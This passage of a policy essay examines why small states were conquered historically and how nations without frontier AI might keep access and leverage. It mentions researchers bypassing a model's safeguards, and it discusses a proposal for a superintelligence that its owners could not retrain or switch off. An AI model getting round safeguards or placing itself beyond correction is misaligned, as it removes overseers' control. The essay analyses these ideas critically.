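Even this may understate the danger outside Europe. Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths' list of nineteenth-century non-Western states starts around 1816, and the number of states falls from then on as colonial empires spread, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*. Herat, in what is now Afghanistan, lasted from 1829 to 1863, and Dagestan from 1834 to 1859.

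Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Poland was one of the largest countries in Europe when Austria, Prussia and Russia began to divide it in 1772, and it vanished in 1795, while hundreds of tiny German states still existed. This supports the argument that weakness need not be dangerous, but it also means that a state can't make itself safe simply by becoming somewhat stronger.

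Location mattered much more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. According to the study of early modern Europe, states in the continent's core were also more likely to die than those at its edges.

Fazal explains the danger to buffer states as a problem of trust. Neither of the rivals a buffer separates can believably promise to leave it alone. Suppose each rival would lose 3 and gain 2 by conquering the buffer, so neither wants it for itself, but each would lose 6 if its enemy took it. A rival that attacks first ends up at −1. One that waits can expect to lose 6 multiplied by the chance that its enemy attacks, so attacking is better once that chance is more than one in six. The enemy is making the same calculation, and each side's suspicion gives the other a reason to attack sooner. Luxembourg avoided being conquered this way in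 1870 but not in 1914.

Trade did little to protect a country from the colonial powers. Fazal found that African and Asian states with commercial treaties were more likely to disappear than countries in Latin America and the Middle East where those powers had opened consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab and Nagpur but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed them. Britain may have opened missions only in countries it had no plan to take, so this does not show that an embassy would have saved Punjab.

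### Why the deaths stopped

Fazal found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. Even if there had been ten cases since then, among an average of 150 states, each state's yearly risk would be about one in 1,200, a sixth of what it was before 1945.

She gives most of the credit to the norm against conquest and to the United States, which had the strength to enforce it and saw it as a way to keep the peace. Nuclear weapons made the great powers more careful, and open trade let countries buy what they might once have seized. According to the summary of her book, violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

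*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) challenges the finding. It covers only the developing world, where sovereign states were not significantly safer after 1945. The groups that did become safer were "territorial contenders", which rule territory without being recognised as states and which the norm was never meant to protect. Few countries in the developing world were sovereign before 1945, so there may be too few state deaths from that period for a fair comparison. But if the result holds, the best evidence for the norm comes from rich countries, many of which also had American troops or an alliance with the United States.

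### The German states, 1803–1806

Statistics can show that a kind of state was at risk, but not what a particular state lacked when it disappeared. The small German states of the Holy Roman Empire had a patron, a set of rules and several rival powers around them. The emperor, usually the ruler of Austria, protected them, and imperial courts heard their complaints against bigger neighbours. Maass's chapter describes the Empire as a defensive organisation with the beginnings of collective security.

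France destroyed this protection by defeating Austria. In the treaty of Lunéville in 1801, the emperor accepted French rule over the German lands west of the Rhine and agreed that princes who had lost territory there would get land further east, which had to come from other German states. German princes sent agents to Paris to bargain, and many paid bribes to French officials. The plan that the Empire adopted in February 1803 abolished nearly all the states ruled by bishops and abbots, and left only 6 of the 51 free cities independent. Three years later Napoleon brought sixteen German rulers into the Confederation of the Rhine and let them absorb dozens of smaller neighbours. The emperor dissolved the Empire that August.

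Most of the land went to mid-sized states such as Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg, and Prussia took a good share. Austria, Prussia and France had each once had reason to stop the others from taking too much, but now they were dividing the land by agreement. The best explanation for the losses is that the small states' patron could no longer fight for them.

A few survived for odd reasons. Two small Hohenzollern principalities reputedly kept their independence because a princess was friends with Napoleon's wife, Joséphine. Napoleon put Liechtenstein, now one of the richest countries in the world, in his confederation, apparently without asking its prince, who was an Austrian general.

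For most ordinary Germans this kind of state death was mild. They got a new ruler who spoke their language, and probably better roads and higher taxes. How much a state's survival matters to its people depends on who takes over.

### Hawaii, 1893–1898

Hawaii was a kingdom of about 90,000 people with treaties and diplomats abroad. In 1843 Britain and France gave only an assurance that they would not take possession of it, and the United States declined to join them.

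The Kingdom of Hawaii was useful, mostly to the United States. A treaty of 1875 let Hawaiian sugar enter America without duty, and the sugar trade became so important to Hawaii that in 1887 it gave the United States exclusive use of Pearl Harbor as a naval station to renew the treaty. In 1890 the United States removed the duty on sugar from every country and paid a subsidy to its own growers. Hawaii lost its advantage, and its planters could get the subsidy only if Hawaii became part of the United States.

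In January 1893 a group of businessmen and lawyers, mostly of American or European descent, overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani of Hawaii. The American minister in Honolulu landed about 160 sailors and marines and quickly recognised the new government. The queen gave way to avoid bloodshed and appealed to Washington. President Grover Cleveland sided with her, withdrew the annexation treaty and asked the new rulers to step down. They refused, and neither he nor Congress was willing to remove them by force.

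Aeon's *How it became wrong for nations to conquer others* argues that settlers, encouraged by the federal government, were the main force behind American expansion. Hawaii's army and treaties, for example, were meant to deal with foreign governments, but the people who overthrew its queen already lived there.

Annexation took another five years. When President William McKinley tried again in 1897, more than 21,000 Hawaiians signed a petition against it, and his treaty could not get the necessary two-thirds of the Senate. Then the United States went to war with Spain in 1898 and wanted a base on the way to the Philippines. Congress annexed Hawaii that July by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority. Japan had protested, partly because many Japanese lived on the islands, but had dropped its objection, and Britain did not object. Hawaii most lacked an outside power willing to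 oppose the United States. Without one, the islanders' best hope was disagreement among Americans, which delayed annexation only until the war.

### The Baltic states, 1939–1940

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania won independence after the First World War, and in 1920 Soviet Russia signed treaties permanently giving up its claims to them. They joined the League of Nations, made non-aggression pacts with the Soviet Union and declared themselves neutral in 1939. A British naval squadron had helped Estonia and Latvia in their wars of independence, but Britain had not promised to help them again.

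The safety of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania depended on Germany and the Soviet Union opposing each other. On 23 August 1939 the two powers signed a pact with a secret protocol that put Estonia and Latvia in the Soviet sphere, and Lithuania soon followed. In the autumn Moscow demanded military bases in all three countries. Each agreed, hoping to keep its government. About 25,000 Soviet soldiers entered Estonia, more than Estonia had in its own peacetime army.

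In June 1940, while the world was watching the fall of France, the Soviet Union accused Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania of breaking their agreements and sent in many more troops. None of the three fought. After elections that allowed only one list of candidates, the Soviet Union annexed them in August.

The small states mainly lacked the protection of a strong state that had an interest in their independence and an army near enough to help. More rules would have made little difference, because these states already had about as many promises as a small state could get. In the calculation of whether to seize a weaker state, R is the losses that others impose on a conqueror, and the pact removed most of it in a single night.

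Annexation had far worse consequences for the people of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania than for the Germans whose small states were absorbed in 1803. Soviet police deported more than 40,000 people from the three countries in June 1941 and about 90,000 in March 1949.

The United States refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, and Fazal writes that Franklin Roosevelt was willing to delay an alliance with the Soviet Union because Moscow demanded recognition. The refusal did not free the three countries at the time, but when they regained their independence half a century later, in 1991, they could present it as the end of an occupation instead of a secession. Fazal estimates that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and identifies nationalist resistance to the conqueror as an important predictor of their return.

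### Kuwait, 1990–1991

Iraq claimed Kuwait when Kuwait became independent from Britain in 1961, and British troops returned within days to protect it. By 1990 Britain had long since withdrawn from the Gulf. The United States had escorted Kuwaiti oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War, but no treaty obliged it to defend Kuwait. According to the Iraqi transcript of a meeting in July 1990, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, that her government had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait.

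Iraq had borrowed heavily from Kuwait for its war with Iran, and accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and drilling sideways into an Iraqi field. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, controlled Kuwait within about two days and soon declared it an Iraqi province. The UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal on the day of the invasion, imposed sanctions within a week and authorised force in November. A US-led coalition attacked in January 1991 and drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

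Maass mentions Kuwait as evidence that a strong state can no longer simply take a weak one. Kuwait is good evidence that enforcement is possible, but several things made it unusually easy there. Iraq was much weaker than the countries enforcing the rule. The Soviet Union, which might have vetoed action ten years earlier, wanted good relations with the West. And Kuwait had about a tenth of the world's known oil reserves and bordered Saudi Arabia, which had much more. By contrast, when Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, the Security Council told it to leave, but no state enforced this, and Indonesia stayed for 24 years.

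Kuwait's wealth, which had attracted Saddam, also helped to drive him out. Its large foreign investments paid for its government in exile and covered about 16 billion dollars of the coalition's costs. But Kuwait had no clear threat in place beforehand to deter him. If American soldiers had been there in July, he would probably not have attacked. The war that restored the country killed tens of thousands of people, most of them Iraqis, and left more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells on fire.

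### What each state lacked

| | German states, 1803–1806 | Hawaii, 1893–1898 | Baltic states, 1939–1940 | Kuwait, 1990–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patron | The emperor, after France had beaten him | None | None | Informal American support, no defence treaty |
| Rival powers | Divided the land by agreement | Britain acquiesced, Japan gave way | Germany signed the region over to the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union voted with the United States against Iraq |
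| Enforcement of rules | Courts without an army | None; Britain and France had promised only their own restraint | None; the League did nothing | Sanctions, then war |
| Usefulness | Land to pay larger princes | Sugar and a harbour | Ports and a forward defence | Oil |
| Speed | Five years from Lunéville to the end of the Empire | Five years from coup to annexation | Ten months from bases to annexation | Two days; liberation seven months later |
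| Missing protection that best explains the loss | A patron able to fight | A power willing to oppose the United States | A nearby power with an interest in their independence | A clear threat before the invasion |

All four places were useful to somebody, and what made them useful could be seized. Hawaii's harbour and Kuwait's oil stayed where they were when the government changed. This supports the earlier distinction between countries that depend on trust and skilled people and countries that depend on a place or a mineral. The cases can't show that countries relying on trust and skills are safe, because none of the four was much like modern Singapore.

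Fazal argues that rivals attack the buffer states between them because they can't trust each other, but some buffer states were safer while the rivalry lasted. The German and Baltic states survived for as long as the rivals on either side opposed each other, and disappeared when those rivals made a deal. Poland's neighbours also agreed on its three partitions. Dividing a buffer is another way for rivals to deal with their distrust, because neither then has to worry that the other will get all of it. A buffer is therefore safest when its neighbours are hostile but deterred, and in danger when they are about to fight or settle their differences at its expense.

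Extra time did little to help small states that had no one to call on. The Hawaiians had five years to organise, and the Baltic governments had ten months after Soviet soldiers arrived. Kuwait was conquered in two days but restored because stronger states wanted it back. Speed still matters when allies are willing to help but need time to assemble an army, and an invader who faced a slower or more divided coalition than the one Saddam faced might have kept the country he took.

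### System or choice

Long explains how small states fare differently than Maass does. He thinks a small state in any dispute with a great power should ask how far the great power's current policy is from what the small state wants, how much the great power's leaders care about the issue, and whether those leaders agree among themselves.

From 1893 to 1897, American leaders disagreed about annexing Hawaii and had more pressing concerns, which left room for the islanders' petition to help defeat a treaty. In 1898, the Spanish-American War made the islands seem urgent and persuaded most of the doubters. Hawaii had not become any weaker, and the international system had changed little, but Hawaii had lost its chance to influence American policy. Estonia had no such chance in 1940, because Stalin alone decided Soviet policy and cared a great deal about the Baltic coast.

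Long's evidence consists largely of pairs of small states from the same region, one of which he judges more successful. For example, Bhutan managed relations with its giant neighbours better than Nepal did, and Estonia has done better against Russia since 1991 than Moldova has. Both states in each pair were in the same international system, so the system can't explain the difference. But his cases concern security, money and freedom of action in recent decades, when small states were rarely at risk of disappearing. They show that choices affect how well a small state does, but they are weak evidence on whether choices would have saved one in 1803 or 1940.

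Finland is the best evidence from these years that a small state's decision can matter. The pact of August 1939 put it in the Soviet sphere too, and Moscow demanded territory and a base that autumn. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded in November. The Finns fought for more than three months, lost about 25,000 soldiers and gave up about a tenth of their territory, but they kept their independence, then and after 1945. The evidence is not conclusive, because Finland had forests and lakes that favoured the defender, one short fortified front near Leningrad, and a friendly Sweden next door. Estonia is flat, and in 1939 it was about an eighth of Finland's size. Its leaders may have been right that fighting would have led to annexation anyway, with more deaths. If the three Baltic armies had planned to fight together, they might have raised C, the cost of conquest, enough to get better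 terms, but they had never agreed on a common defence.

The drop in state death after 1945 is harder for Long to explain. It affected nearly all small states at once, and they did not all become better at diplomacy in the same year, so Maass's kind of explanation handles it much better than an account of particular relationships. However, Maass can't explain why Liechtenstein outlived the Empire when larger neighbours did not, and a historian who studies letters and marriages perhaps can.

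Kolnberger suggests that small states are themselves part of the international system and can influence whether they survive by being numerous and demanding rules, even when none of them is powerful alone. After Napoleon's defeat, so many small German states remained that the great powers had to find some arrangement for them, and the result was the German Confederation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for the loyalty of even the tiniest new countries.

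The four cases don't show how much a small state's survival depends on its own choices. They were chosen because they are losses, which creates the opposite bias from choosing Luxembourg and Singapore. They also leave out every small state that avoided invasion through a good decision, such as a successful concession or a well-timed alliance. The cases do rule out the strong claims that survival depends entirely on the international system or entirely on the state's own choices. A permissive system did not prevent Kuwait's conquest, and Lithuania could not have avoided annexation in the summer of 1940 by negotiating.

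The next few decades may be more informative. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal argues that the norm against conquest is eroding and names the buffer states she thinks are most at risk. They include the former Soviet republics between Russia and NATO, Mongolia between Russia and China, Nepal and Bhutan between China and India, and Kuwait between Iran and Saudi Arabia. If the norm collapses, Maass would expect all of them to become less safe at about the same time. Long would expect Bhutan to do better than Nepal.

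## Nations without frontier AI

A country that builds no frontier AI can still have fairly good AI, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run these open-weight models, and the developers can't take them back. Comparing the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind is therefore one way to estimate how far behind a country would be if the leading companies refused to serve it.

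Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged the leading models by an average of four months since January. Its researchers scored models on an index that combines many tests. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which it would have roughly matched the leading model, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

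The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. The leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the index can't score them.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October 2026 Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't form a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026)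 write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, rich.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects the gap to grow. The chips needed to train and run a leading model cost more each year, and the leading companies have the revenue to buy them. They also use their own models to build the next ones. Followers have caught up partly by studying the leaders' models, which is harder when the leaders restrict access. Leicht also thinks Chinese companies are giving up on publishing model weights. Access to closed models may also get scarcer, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the computing power that supplies it. Sellers would then have to choose among their customers.

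Even a steady lag would matter more if AI improved faster. If a useful capability doubled every year, a country four months behind would face rivals about 1.26 times as capable as itself. If it doubled every month, they would be 16 times as capable. How much this matters depends on what the AI is for. Leicht accepts that discovering a new material a few months early may be worth little if a factory takes two years to build. But in cyberattacks or financial trading, a country's AI competes directly with its opponents' AI, so no fixed level of capability is good enough.

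### Chips and models that Washington withheld

Open-weight models need chips, and the best chips are mostly designed in the United States. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy as many advanced AI chips as they liked, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country was limited to roughly 50,000 chips up to 2027, with extra allowances for small orders and approved companies.

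The US AI diffusion rule capped exports of advanced AI chips to Luxembourg, Singapore and Iceland, but not to Denmark, Norway or Belgium. Luxembourg, Iceland and Portugal were the only founding members of NATO subject to the caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

The cap on chips would probably not have hurt Iceland, Luxembourg or Singapore much, because it was as high for Iceland as for India. It allowed about one chip for every 8 people in Iceland, every 14 in Luxembourg and every 124 in Singapore. It would have mattered if one of them had wanted to host computing for the rest of the world. The rule is more interesting as evidence about shelter, because Iceland had a defence agreement with the United States and still didn't get the best terms on chips.

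In 2026 Washington began to restrict the models themselves. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to release publicly, according to Just Security. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Leicht writes that the first group included no company or government outside the United States, and that when Anthropic wanted to extend access, Washington objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Britain had some access, since AISI tested the model.

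In June Anthropic added around 150 organisations to the programme, which then had partners in more than 15 countries. According to 9to5Mac, they included Samsung and NATO. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a purely Icelandic organisation could not affect nearly that many, though Icelanders benefit when someone repairs software they use.

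Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June with stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everybody that day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

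The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it disappeared. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, returned first to a group of American organisations. Older Claude models stayed available to customers abroad throughout.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic said that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This is one party's account of a dispute, but nobody seems to have meant the order as a threat to other countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (DW).

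Foreign customers lost Fable 5 because of a disagreement between an American company and its government, much as Iceland lost its American base because the Americans wanted their aircraft elsewhere. American customers lost access too, which must have added to the pressure for a quick solution. A company able to check customers' nationality could obey the next order to cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, and a future administration might then leave the order in force much longer.

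### What a large lead would do to C and R

A lead of four or six months does not make conquering another country easy. The claim that small states' protections would carry over to AI has to hold for much larger leads, and nobody knows whether those will happen. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists three things that would make the leader more powerful relative to everyone else: how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the leader depends on outside suppliers. It concludes that progress could be very fast, very sustained and very concentrated, though this is uncertain.

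AI could raise or lower the cost of conquest, C. Small states are short of soldiers, so drones and automated defences might help a rich one more than they help its larger neighbours. Singapore, for example, has fewer young men to conscript each decade but plenty of money to replace them with machines. If the attacker's AI is only slightly better than the defender's, C might well rise. If it is much better, the attacker could disable the defender's systems before the fighting starts and invade without losing any of its own people.

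Automated industry would weaken Brooks's case against conquest, and AI could also make occupation easier by replacing many of the people now needed to watch a hostile population. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and the same tools would presumably work on a conquered country.

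R, the losses that others would impose on the attacker, depends mainly on whether another strong power exists. While China and the United States remain close in AI, each can still punish the other for seizing a third country. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI upsets the nuclear balance and leaves its rivals subject to its will. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that if progress were fast enough, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

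The idea that AI could let the leading country escape nuclear retaliation is the most speculative part of the pessimists' case. The leader would have to find nearly every missile and submarine its rival owns, or be able to shoot down whatever it missed, and be confident of this without ever having tried it. Better software would not immediately make submarines easy to find. But France's and Britain's warheads mainly protect France and Britain. A small state relies on another country being willing to risk a war for it, and that willingness could disappear long before nuclear deterrence between the great powers does.

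If rivals think the leader is about to become unbeatable, they may attack its AI programme first. Small states could be badly hurt in the resulting war even if they had no part in the dispute, as Luxembourg was in 1914.

### Trade with a leader that can make everything

T, the trade and cooperation that the stronger state would lose, should shrink as its own machines improve. *AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that its author calls fairly speculative, argues that trade and the rules-based order rest on countries needing each other, so a country that became far more productive than the rest would gain less from trade and have less reason to uphold the rules.

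In standard economics, a country that is better at making everything still gains from trade, as long as its advantage is larger for some goods than for others, but the gain can be tiny. In an invented example, the leader needs one hour of machine time to make either a robot arm or a batch of vaccine. A small country needs 20 hours for an arm and 10 for a batch, and it has 10,000 hours available. Without trade, it could make 500 arms. If it instead makes 1,000 batches of vaccine and trades each for three-quarters of an arm, it gets 750 arms.

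The leader spends 750 hours making arms to trade for the small country's vaccine, which would have taken it 1,000 hours to make, so it gains 250 hours. If it has a million hours, that is 0.025 per cent. If the trade ended, the small country would lose a third of its arms, while the leader would lose almost nothing. Both sides gain from the exchange, so the small country could be prosperous, but its prosperity would give the leader almost no reason to treat it well.

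This might be a long way off, because the leaders currently depend on foreign suppliers for things they can't make themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. T is therefore high today for a few countries, though Luxembourg and Iceland have no comparable companies.

### Which change has to outrun which

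In the invented example where V was 10, the three protections C, R and T added up to 12, so attacking was not worthwhile. If a large AI lead cut those protections to a total of 2, the state would be safe only if V had also fallen below 2. A weak state's safety therefore depends on whether the value of what it has stays below the combined strength of its protections. C, R and T could all fall close to zero, but V is less likely to while anybody wants land, minerals or bases.

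The value of seizing a small state's resources might rise before it falls. Countries racing to build AI need electricity, minerals and chip factories, and they want to keep these away from rivals. Later, a leader with abundant energy and machines that can mine poor ores might find foreign deposits hardly worth taking. A small state with such resources could therefore be in most danger during the race.

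Wealth alone wouldn't remove a leader's incentive to seize things, so optimists who argue that a very rich leader wouldn't bother need an extra assumption. Suppose the leader becomes so rich that an extra dollar matters to it only a tenth as much as before. V shrinks to a tenth of its size, but so do C and T, because they are mostly money too. If V was 10, C was 2 and T was 1, the value of seizure falls from 7 to 0.7, which is still positive.

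Suppose that the leader's voters would object to the seizure, and that their objection matters to it as much as a loss of 3, however rich it is. We can count this loss under R. Before the leader grows richer, the total is 10 − 2 − 1 − 3 = 4, so it attacks. Afterwards the total is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 3 = −2.3, so it doesn't. Wealth can therefore protect the weak if some reason against seizure doesn't shrink as the leader grows richer, such as voters' disapproval, a law, or its rulers' conscience. Even a modest reason would be enough. But a government with automated soldiers and police may not need to worry much about what its voters think, and then nothing would be left to make seizure unattractive.

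Coercion would become easier well before seizure did, because the leading AI nation could threaten to withdraw its AI, as Leicht warns. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), nations without their own AI have to accept the risks of relying on foreign suppliers. The more a country's hospitals, banks and army depend on a foreign model, the more the country would give up to keep access.

### Trading data centres for access

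Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier developer to tax and regulate. Americans who lose their jobs to AI can vote for a government that can tax the companies responsible, but workers in Italy or Chile can't. He thinks these countries could end up on a "permanent periphery", where people live well by today's standards, and perhaps better each year, but fall further behind and have no say in what happens.

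He expects them to get there by trying to protect themselves. A government worried about dependence might require its offices to buy domestic AI, and then discourage companies from using American AI. Those companies would have worse tools than their foreign competitors, so they would ask for protection, which would have to cover more and more of the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a time and then competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Most rich countries today have ageing populations and slow growth, and they would be trying to re-enter a world economy that was speeding up.

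Leicht advises countries without frontier AI to secure access to American AI while they still have something to offer. American developers need more computing power than they can easily build at home, so other countries can offer them land, electricity and permits for data centres in return for guaranteed access. He thinks Washington would find such a deal hard to break because it would lose computing capacity it was already using. He also prefers contracts with the companies to treaties with the government, since a company with billions invested abroad would lobby against any attempt to cut off its hosts.

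The second part of the plan is to hold on to bottlenecks, which AI makes more valuable because it can't easily replace them. Besides Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, Leicht mentions South Korean memory chips, German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing, and Indian drug production. Countries with none of these might still have tourism, health care and crafts, which stay expensive when everything else gets cheaper. Leicht also recommends Danish-style labour laws, which make it easy to dismiss workers but support and retrain them generously. He admits that none of these positions is permanent, and that they require accepting "deeply entrenched technological dependence".

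The June 2026 cut-off is a problem for his plan. The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so a data centre in Reykjavík would not have kept Icelanders connected. Anthropic also complied within hours. It argued publicly against the decision and got it reversed, but only after training a new safeguard and working with the government for more than two weeks.

A host government could, however, cut off a data centre's electricity. That gives it leverage like Iceland's during the Cod Wars, when Iceland could threaten to close the Keflavík base. The Americans eventually stopped needing Keflavík, and they could stop needing a foreign data centre too. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so the data centre's operator would regularly have to decide whether to replace them there or somewhere else.

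Leicht also estimates that building their own frontier model would cost other democracies about 500 billion dollars over four years, plus some 100 billion for every six months of delay. His ideal group is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. Together they could afford it, since the annual cost is less than 0.4 per cent of their combined output. If they paid in proportion to output, Luxembourg's share of the total would be about 1.4 billion dollars. Leicht thinks a shared model is the only real insurance against both a decisive American lead and an unreliable American government.

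But he doubts that the project will happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no obvious customers. He compares it to a warplane, which governments buy to have rather than to profit from, but few governments see AI that way yet. Britain, South Korea and Japan might prefer their own arrangements with Washington. The project would need about three million advanced American chips and, at first, American programming tools, and the United States could refuse to supply either. It could also impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. The members would probably have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips in return, so they would need to be united and willing to take risks before they had built anything.

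### A superintelligence that refuses

Like Leicht, Davidson wants middle powers to secure access to American frontier AI. Unlike Leicht, he doesn't suggest that they start their own frontier project, because he thinks it would be very hard for them to catch up. His Forethought essay relies much more on the option of turning to China. If the United States denies its allies access, he thinks their only alternative is to side with China, and that they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead of the United States. The threat gives them leverage only if Washington believes they would carry it out.

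He suggests other ways for middle powers to keep leverage. They could buy large stakes in AI companies once those companies go public, and build factories, robots and batteries, which become more useful as AI improves. Those with nuclear weapons should keep the ability to strike back. Late in the process, middle powers could demand kill switches in American data centres, so that allies could destroy the computers if the United States broke its promise of access.

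Davidson thinks access alone might be enough. AI is worth little without factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If their owners capture most of the gains, and several AI companies compete for their business, the middle powers could stay economically important indefinitely. This claim that T will stay high depends on factories and skilled workers remaining scarce, and very capable AI might supply both cheaply.

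The second stage of Davidson's proposal is for when the middle powers run out of leverage. By then, they should have got the United States to build its superintelligence so that it refuses to help crush them. The United States could still grow far richer than everyone else, but it would not have the means to attack. Older promises to small states all depended on somebody choosing to keep them. The powers that guaranteed Luxembourg in 1867 could decide that the guarantee didn't oblige them to fight, whereas Davidson wants the superintelligence itself to be unusable for an attack.

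His own main objection is that this would require an "insane degree" of irrevocable hand-off to AI. An AI that refuses to attack is no protection if its owners can retrain it, switch it off, replace it with a more obedient one or send soldiers to the data centre. The promise would bind only if they could do none of these things. The United States would in effect have to hand military and political control to a machine permanently, and Americans might reasonably find that far more frightening than the loss of other countries' independence.

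The second objection is that the promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors might be able to check how the developer trained the AI, but they would also need to know whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. He thinks a realistic transfer of control would be gradual, with no clear moment at which it became irreversible. It would therefore be unclear when the weaker countries became safe.

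In a milder version, Davidson suggests that allies press now for military AI that obeys international law and for openness about the *model specs* of AI that the US government uses. Model specs are documents in which developers set out how they want their AI to behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could reassure other governments that fear its AI, also lists writing respect for sovereignty into model specs as one option. The government could later change the spec, but that would take time and involve people who might object or leak the change, so other countries could get some warning.

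Davidson stresses that the weaker countries' leverage shrinks as they wait. They are therefore best able to demand these protections early, when few of their leaders think they will need them. He also lists disadvantages of middle powers becoming stronger, including a greater risk of war and more pressure to race.

### Betting on a patron

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is more pessimistic about leverage. In its scenario, once AI can do most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage grows until the leader can overwhelm everyone. Countries such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay this by withholding supplies, but the superpowers could probably replace them within "a handful of years". Nuclear threats would not help much either, because it is hard to specify which step in AI research would trigger a strike, and a country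 can't carry out the threat gradually.

That leaves most middle powers with what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. For this to work, the patron has to reach overwhelming AI first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war with its rivals, and then respect the ally's sovereignty, although the ally would have no recourse if it didn't. If each of these four had an 80 per cent chance, an invented and perhaps generous figure, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent.

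Countries that stay neutral face most of the same dangers as countries that bet on a superpower, so those dangers don't show that the bet is a bad idea. If AI escapes human control or the superpowers fight a large war, neutral countries suffer too. If one superpower wins, neutral countries also depend on its restraint. The case for allying is therefore that it makes the right superpower more likely to win, or makes the winner treat the ally better. Great powers have sometimes rewarded their allies after a victory, as the United States did with Marshall aid after 1945, but it also wanted their help against the Soviet Union. A superpower with no rivals left wouldn't have that reason.

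One proposal for stopping the race is a treaty among middle powers that would restrict trade in AI chips and services with countries that pursue superintelligence, and would punish further steps with sanctions and eventually an embargo. The treaty would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's output and a fifth of its people. The plan depends on acting quickly, because a superpower that thinks it is close to winning might put up with an embargo for a few years.

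The paper relies heavily on the assumption that better AI quickly brings overwhelming power of every other kind. If factories, energy and testing hold the leader back, its lead would grow more slowly, and suppliers would keep their leverage for longer than the paper expects.

### The Emirates and the price of alignment

Chatham House, a research institute in London, considers a less extreme future and is therefore more hopeful. It describes four options for middle powers. They can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands does, or align closely with one superpower. They can pool resources with one another, as in the EU, or hedge by combining technology from several suppliers. Its examples of hedging are Japan and Singapore.

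The United Arab Emirates is an example of alignment with the United States. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant data centres. The Emirates gave up hopes of technological independence in exchange for investment and access to advanced American models. They had money, energy and a useful location to bargain with, and Chatham House calls them "a valued partner, not a vassal state". They depend on American technology, but their investments help the United States stay ahead.

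This fits the definition of shelter. The drawbacks, according to Chatham House, are that an aligned country may have to adopt its patron's rules and standards, loses access to the rival bloc's technology, and has little room for manoeuvre if the patron's priorities change. Chatham House recommends written guarantees of access and enough local expertise to switch suppliers. Both would help in a dispute like the one in June 2026, but a guarantee from an American company doesn't override an American export order.

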